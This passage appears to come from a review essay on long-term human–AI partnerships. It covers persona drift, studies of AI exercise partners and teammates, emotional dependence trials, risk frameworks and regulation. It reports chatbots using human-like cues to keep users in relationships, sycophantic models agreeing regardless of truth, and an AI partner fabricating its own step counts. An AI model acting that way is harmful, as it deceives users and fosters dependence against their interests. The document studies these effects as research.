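Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found drift in the opposite direction, away from the ordinary assistant. They recorded activity inside three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while the models behaved normally and while they played hundreds of other roles. They averaged the activity for each condition and used the difference as an axis to measure how assistant-like each reply was. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to normal when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted a long way when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI.

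Both results make sense if the current conversation tends to outweigh the character a model started with. Recipe requests are typical for an assistant, so they pull a model playing HAL 9000 back towards its normal behaviour, while an emotional conversation pulls a normal assistant away from it. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis. They also limited drift by stopping the model's internal activity from moving too far along the axis.

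Coding sessions can last much longer. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They copied the conversation at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, so that the question could not affect the session itself. A language model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. The measure of drift was

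drift = average score after meaningless filler text − average score after the real session

After one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler of the same length, so length alone could not explain the difference. In a typical change, a model that had denied having preferences now said it preferred Python.

In the full set of sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 cases. A short reminder that it was an AI assistant brought scores back up for nearly every model.

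The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average drift was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but scores from other judge models differed even on the direction of the drift. The score also measures how a reply sounds, not how useful it is. Some older models started failing to follow instructions about the format of their answers. But when agents continued the same task, access to the real history improved their next steps because it contained the details of the work.

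In an extension in September 2026, newer models differed widely in how much they drifted. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. So when an agent switches to a new model, the person working with it may notice a bigger change in its character than any that develops during their work together.

### Six months with an exercise partner

Measurements of drift do not show how people feel about an agent after several months. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 280 students in Lausanne to exercise alone, with another student, or with an AI partner called Alex, which looked either human or like a cyborg. An app gave everyone a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Students with a partner could follow the partner's progress and exchange messages.

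Alex ran on GPT-4o and always presented itself as an AI. It wrote to the student at 1 p.m. if there had been no messages for 24 hours. It also reported its own step counts, which GPT-4o made up to give the student a manageable challenge. The partnerships lasted three months, from October 2024 to January 2025, and the app then recorded steps for another three months.

Students with a human partner felt more strongly that somebody was there, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Students with Alex reported a closer working bond, at 4.0 to 4.5 points compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for those with a human partner. These differences stayed much the same across three monthly questionnaires. In interviews, students said a human partner might offer a real connection but might also let them down. One said, "You feel stupid when you try too hard and just get curt replies." Alex was reliably encouraging,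 but few students felt close to it.

Silacci and colleagues conclude that people offer a richer connection, while AI partners offer steadier support. But the comparison put the human partners at a disadvantage. They were strangers, some pairs never exchanged a message, and they had no equivalent of the timer that prompted Alex to write. A friend who had agreed to check in every day might have done much better on both measures.

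The steadier support did not lead to more exercise. The table shows how weekly steps changed compared with the two weeks before the partnerships began, on the scale used in the study's statistical model.

| Group | During the partnership | In the three months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Human partner | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Alex as a cyborg | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| Alex as a human | −0.21 | +0.02 |

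Both groups with Alex did significantly worse on step counts over time than students who exercised alone, while the group with human partners did not differ significantly from those students. These results go against the paper's prediction that partners would increase people's steps, which the paper describes as partly supported. Only 128 of the 280 students provided step data for the full six months, so the results may not apply to those who dropped out.

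The study also claims that coherent behaviour mattered more than surface realism. In interviews, many of the students partnered with Alex said they soon paid little attention to its appearance. They cared more about whether it acted as they expected an AI partner to, and some disliked its repetitive messages or being urged to walk when they couldn't. The questionnaires are consistent with this, since students felt no closer to the human-looking Alex than to the cyborg. The claim is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because both versions were openly artificial and no group had a deliberately incoherent Alex.

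### Five weeks with an AI teammate

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied joint problem-solving in 17 teams of university students, each with an AI teammate running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The teams met online once a week for about ten minutes. In nine teams, the agent questioned ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had overlooked. The agent decided for itself when to join in.

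The students' responses changed at different speeds. They used more social language with the supportive agent from the first session, and this difference stayed about the same. Their ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose and fell with what it had done that week and had little to do with their earlier attitudes to AI. Their view of how well their team worked together changed more slowly. Teams with the supportive agent rated it as less helpful in every session and at first also rated their teamwork lower, so a one-day study would have made the other agent look better. By the end, they rated their teamwork higher than the other teams did.

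There are reasons to be careful about this reversal. The researchers revised both agents after the first session, and the changes may have improved one more than the other. They also excluded a session that had a technical fault. Students may also have felt they were working together better without producing better work.

The agent kept its name and role from week to week but did not remember individual students. The study therefore shows how people get used to an agent, but gives little evidence about what an agent could do if it remembered weeks of shared history.

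### How common are long studies?

Few studies follow the same people and the same agent for several weeks, apart from trials of emotional dependence, and nobody seems to have a complete count. Nixon and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 62 studies of people learning with AI, most of which were one-off experiments. Long studies seem even rarer in workplaces than in classrooms, although many developers have office work in mind.

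A few other studies last long enough to show whether early effects survive. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) ran a month-long test of a personalised AI method of encouraging exercise. In the fourth week, people who used it still did better than a control group at both exercises. Their advantage was larger than in the first week, but the increase could have been due to chance. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) had blind people use a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, to see how they balanced independence with help. It notes that with other technologies, such as virtual reality, novelty effects are strongest just after people start using the technology or after it changes.

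So early effects do not always fade. The students' bond with Alex lasted, the benefit for exercise persisted for a month, and the ranking of the two classroom agents reversed. These studies measured different things in different settings, and none can show what happens after a year.

### Which human limits would help a lasting partner?

The effort of communicating is the limit with the best evidence in its favour. People shorten their descriptions partly because typing takes effort, and Gemma 3 learned to do the same once its training penalised long messages. Penalising long messages makes sense even if the agent doesn't find writing tiring, because its partner has to read everything it writes.

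Forgetting helps people leave old misunderstandings behind and notice that a partner has changed. But people also forget promises, and a partner who forgot what was agreed months ago would be exasperating. An agent can get the benefit without the loss by keeping a full record and giving less weight to old evidence about what someone likes or means. It should still give commitments full weight, however old they are, until somebody changes them.

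Simulated tiredness would probably not have helped Alex, because being available every day was one of its main advantages over human partners. The students' reaction to its invented steps also suggests that they would not have believed it was tired. One dismissed the steps as "arbitrary numbers" because nobody was actually walking. A student who saw that a human partner had gone out in the rain might feel obliged to go too, but Alex could not create that obligation because it made no real effort.

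Alex did need to take better account of when *students* were tired or busy. The trial ran through an exam period, and some stressed students found Alex's reminders badly timed or too insistent. An agent that had the exam dates could have delayed its reminders until the exams were over.

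## What are the risks of human-like agents, and how are they assessed?

Suppose Leila, who advises a housing ministry, works with the same agent for a year. It remembers her projects, asks about her weekend and helps her think through every briefing. By the end of the year, she might trust it on subjects it handles badly, feel lost when it is offline, or no longer form her own view before asking for the agent's, even if no single conversation looked harmful.

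Excessive human-likeness, which people tend to blame for such problems, is only part of the cause. Several of them would also arise with an agent that did not have a human-like manner.

### Which features cause which risks?

| Risk | Main cause | Would a machine-like manner prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust beyond the agent's competence | Fluent, warm replies, even on subjects the model handles badly | Partly |
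| Emotional dependence | Conduct that seeks a relationship, available at any hour | Partly |
| Manipulation | Claims of hurt or need, from a product whose owner profits if people stay | Partly |
| Loss of skill | The agent does the user's thinking | No |
| Imitation without consent | Close behavioural fidelity to one person | No, since a flat style can still carry someone's judgements |
| Inherited bias | Training on records of human decisions | No |
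| Sameness of thought | Many people using one model | No |

A language model's warm manner is poor evidence of good work, even though people reasonably take a colleague's attentive listening as a sign of care over the work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not the users are right. Leila could therefore trust an agent more because it is warm, even when the training that made it warm has also made it less reliable.

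The same warmth can be used to manipulate people. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) counts 11 cases in users' stories where chatbots used human-like cues to keep people in intimate relationships. In one example, the cues pressured people to keep their accounts. Stories about addiction cannot show how common such manipulation is. Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary kindness. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant's chatbot tended to answer personal troubles with expressions of care, which may have reinforced the participant's reliance on it.

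Risks can also come from the incentives of the companies that own the agents. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a workshop with 13 researchers, regulators and civil-society experts. One of the participants' main worries was that companies profit from keeping people engaged, while their systems collect data on moods and motives that reveal when someone is easy to influence.

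People can lose skills by relying on tools that have no warmth, as when they use a calculator and forget how to do sums. A thought partner may do more damage because it can join in at every stage of reasoning, from framing the question to writing the answer, which leaves fewer stages to practise. There is little direct evidence of this. Pi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who often used AI tools did worse on critical thinking, especially younger people. But this may be because people who find critical thinking hard are more likely to turn to AI.

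An agent needs little material to imitate someone, as the interview-based simulations of Americans and the chess model Maia4All showed. If Leila left, the ministry could train an agent on her old briefings and keep producing advice in her style. Griefbots imitate people who have died and can no longer object. Most studies of risk look at effects on the person using the agent, so they would miss harm to the person it copies.

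High fidelity makes the risk of bias worse. If officials have always paid less attention to letters with spelling mistakes, an agent trained to match their decisions will do the same, and this will raise its fidelity score. Finding the bias requires a standard other than the officials' own decisions. An agent can also be more biased than the people it learned from. The Pew Research Center's synthetic survey samples exaggerated differences between groups, so a simulated public might give Leila a more stereotyped picture of tenants than real tenants would.

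Agents vary less than people do, so people who rely on them can come to think alike. If three advisers each overlook a flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on one agent that also overlooks it 20% of the time, that figure rises to 20%. Agents that varied as much as people do would reduce this risk.

### Six kinds of risk in Leila's year

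*Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether they appear in the moment, in an individual over time, or in society. At each level, it separates how well the system performs from how people use it, which gives six categories. Here is how they might apply to Leila.

| Level | Source | Risk | Leila's year |
|---|---|---|---|
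| In the moment | System | Generic deliberation | The agent discusses rent controls at length but misses a local law that rules them out |
| In the moment | Use | Unclear credit and blame | A briefing contains a serious error, and nobody can tell whose it was because both partners shaped every paragraph |
| Individual | System | Manipulation | The agent nudges her towards policies that benefit its developer |
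| Individual | Use | Loss of skill | By December she struggles to outline a briefing alone |
| Society | System | Fragility | An outage during a housing emergency halts work in every ministry that uses the agent |
| Society | Use | Sameness of thought | Advisers in ten regions propose the same scheme, although their housing problems differ |

Separating risks that come from the system from those that come from its use helps to show who should act. The developer can improve the agent's knowledge of local law, while the ministry can ask Leila to write down her own view before she consults the agent. But the two sources of risk often combine. If the agent agrees too readily and Leila stops checking its answers, her judgement may get worse for both reasons.

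The framework is mainly about reasoning and has no separate category for emotional dependence. Dependence would fit at the individual level, as a risk from use if Leila simply grows attached and as a risk from the system if the agent encourages it. Imitation fits less well, because the person it harms may never have used the agent. The paper is a commentary that illustrates risks without estimating how likely they are, so an organisation would still have to decide which ones deserve its attention.

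Oktar and colleagues propose remedies at each level, such as detailed logs to establish who contributed what, regular periods of thinking alone, and competition between developers so that one system does not dominate. Competition would help protect against outages, but it would do less for diversity of thought if the competing models gave similar advice. Oktar and colleagues also point out that an authority that measured and corrected sameness of thought could end up controlling thought.

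### What trials lasting several weeks found

Emotional dependence is the risk with the best experimental evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one way to communicate (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one kind of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The analysis covered 981 people.

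The groups differed very little. Both voices led to slightly less loneliness than text, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They also led to less emotional dependence, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less dependent. The engaging voice was the most human-like way of communicating, but it did not produce the most dependence.

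Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because they adjust for how long people talked, which the treatment affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people with text averaged 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the treatment's apparent effect.

The study's more worrying result is that people who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after accounting for their earlier scores. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

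In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whom people would turn to about personal matters. The share willing to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points after a month of discussing personal topics with the chatbot and by 9.5 points when participants chose the topics, but fell by 1.2 points when the topics were non-personal. Willingness to choose a human fell most in the group that discussed personal topics. People can apparently come to prefer an AI for private matters without scoring higher on dependence, which the researchers measured as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

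The people in both analyses were fairly persistent. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 1,558 dropped out or did not meet the study's requirements, mostly because they missed daily tasks or surveys.

Later trials varied other factors. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily a model agreed with people. A Canadian study, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared a chatbot with a human stranger. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI.

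| Trial | People | Length | Main comparison | Social life | Attachment or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | No discernible difference | Sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher out of 100 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral model | Satisfaction with social contact 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | Preference for close friends and family over AI as advisers 0.37 points smaller |
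| UBC | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Chatbot, human stranger or one-sentence journal | Loneliness fell only with the human | Less likely to continue than students with a human partner |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for one day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break | Lower self-reported use two weeks later |

Kirk and colleagues have the clearest evidence about human-like conduct, because they could turn it up and down like a dose. They found a pattern of activity, v, inside Llama 3.1 70B that corresponded to seeking a relationship, for example by claiming emotions or showing personal interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

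new activity = usual activity + λ × v

The model was strongly relationship-seeking with λ at 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. People talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Addiction researchers watch for this combination of wanting something more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed it, some probably by chance because individual ratings fluctuate. The difference between versions is better evidence, with the relationship-seeking ones producing one additional case for every 23 people. The sadness rose mainly in the last week,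 when people were about to lose access, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

Attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were 0.28. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which is slightly reassuring for designers of long-term agents. After a month, people with relationship-seeking versions had grown more attached but were no better or worse off in emotional health.

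Ibrahim and colleagues ran their trial in early 2026 with GPT-4o. Participants discussed situations in which they might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement from the AI could do some harm. Those with the sycophantic version saw other people as much as those with the neutral version but enjoyed it slightly less, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had listed this measure as exploratory. Their analysis suggests that friends and family seemed less understanding by comparison with the AI. People may also seek out such agreement. When 500 other people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

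Zhao and colleagues' trial is the most relevant to Leila, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The trial ran from May to July 2026 and included a two-week break from ChatGPT. During the break, participants met more people in person, and some asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to ChatGPT. They reported no significant change in working time. This suggests that an agent can make people lonelier even if it doesn't act like a friend, by answering questions that would have started a conversation with someone else.

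These results call for caution, partly because everyone knew which group they were in. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6, which may help explain why 26% of the one-day group dropped out but only 14% of the two-week group. Of those who finished the two-week break, 19% had used AI during it. The effect on loneliness was small, although it was still present two weeks after the break ended.

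### What surveys add

Surveys can cover longer periods than trials, but the people surveyed choose how much to use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the website Character.AI more than once and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with people. Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence than surveying them once, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a breakup between two surveys could lead someone to feel worse, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more.

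*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. People who used companions more had smaller social networks, but the paper acknowledges that they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few friends. According to *CoMPASS* (2026), several other surveys link companion use to greater loneliness, while some find that chatbots reduce loneliness about as much as human contact does.

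### How to measure slow harms

All of these trials are much shorter than a year of using an agent. Oktar and colleagues suggest assessing people at regular intervals, with and without the agent, and asking them for reports as they work. Pi and colleagues recommend combining diaries and interviews with logs of what people did.

**Repeated measurement** could work as follows. Every three months, Leila writes one briefing with the agent and another without it, and reviewers mark both without knowing which is which. Similar advisers who do not use an agent take the same tests. Then

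loss of skill = fall in Leila's unaided score − average fall in the other advisers' scores

If her unaided score falls from 70 to 62 while theirs falls from 70 to 68, the estimated loss is 6 points. One person's scores vary too much for this estimate to be reliable, so a ministry would need to average over many advisers. The method would miss any skill that the briefings do not test, such as noticing that a minister has asked the wrong question. People also get better at tests with practice, which can hide a decline if the two groups practise differently. If the developer updates the model partway through the year, the year's results cover more than one version of the agent.

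**A period without the agent** shows what people do when they cannot rely on it, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but a lost routine can look like a lost skill. Leila might write badly on the first day because all her notes are in the agent's memory, and recover within a week. A short break would overstate the damage, while a long one could understate it by giving her time to relearn the skill. The people at greatest risk may also refuse to take part. Zhao and colleagues included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who would have found it hardest.

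**Reports during the work** capture things that people forget later. Leila might note that she felt rushed, or that she accepted a paragraph without reading the source. But she can report only what she notices, and slow changes are hard to notice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better after them, so these reports did not reveal their lower satisfaction with other people. Frequent questions also interrupt the work, and asking Leila whether she relies on the agent may make her rely on it less that day. Logs avoid both problems by recording, for example, how quickly she accepts suggestions. But they cannot show whether a quick acceptance was careless or sensible, and they give her employer a detailed record of how she thinks.

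None of these methods would show whether the advisers had begun to think alike, because each is used on one person at a time. The ministry would have to compare many advisers' briefings from before and after they started using the agent. Even if the briefings had become more alike, the advisers might agree because they had all found the right answer.

Developers can test an agent's conduct before release much more quickly. *CoMPASS* simulates a user who withdraws from people and becomes almost wholly dependent on the chatbot, then checks whether the model encourages this. The case is deliberately extreme, and the test measures the model's behaviour, not its effects on users.

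### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China all regulate human-like AI, but different features bring a system under their rules.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told no later than their first interaction, so Leila might see one notice in January and none for the rest of the year. The notice protects people from deception, but it probably does little to prevent attachment. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

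Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This test is hard to meet when harm builds up slowly. Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake to disclose it, with some exceptions. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, so the rule would not cover an agent that wrote briefings in Leila's style. Data protection law might still restrict the use of her records.

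California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must

- give a clear notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human;
- maintain a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services;
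- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. A work agent like Leila's might well be exempt, even though Zhao and colleagues found social effects among people who used AI mainly for work.

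China has rules specifically for human-like services. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies published interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Article 2 limits them to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction and imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). An agent that only discussed housing policy would probably not be covered. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions users' emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services.

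Chinese organisations may also face ethics checks earlier in development. According to Latham & Watkins, separate measures from March 2026 require an ethics committee for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and an expert review for some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

### Can human-like conduct protect people?

A warm agent can make people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, and the analysis left out anyone who missed a day, so the study is better evidence of immediate relief than of lasting change. Similarly, students in the Canadian trial were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing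 in a journal, but two weeks of using it did not make them less lonely.

Immediate relief may matter most to someone in a crisis. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A survey can't show what would have happened to them without the app. The same review describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

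Making an agent colder also has risks. Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their model at the end of the month. Of those who did, 16% with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% with the other versions. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the engaging voice. People who spent a long time with the neutral voice each day also saw less of other people than similarly heavy text users, although this again depends on how long people chose to talk.

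Some of the protection comes from a difference between AI and people. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants expected an AI to judge them less than a human stranger would, and this expectation was one of the main predictors of choosing to confide in it. Someone too ashamed to tell another person might still tell an AI. But people who talk to an AI tend to choose one again. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI the next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

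Shi and colleagues suggest that an agent could encourage people to contact someone they know when a conversation turns emotional, as a good friend might. ChatGPT did something similar in Fang and colleagues' trial, where about 23% of its text messages reminded people of the value of human connection, more than in either voice version. Yet people who used text ended the month slightly lonelier and more dependent than those who used voice. The reminders may still have helped, since the groups differed in other ways, but they were evidently not enough to give text users the better result.
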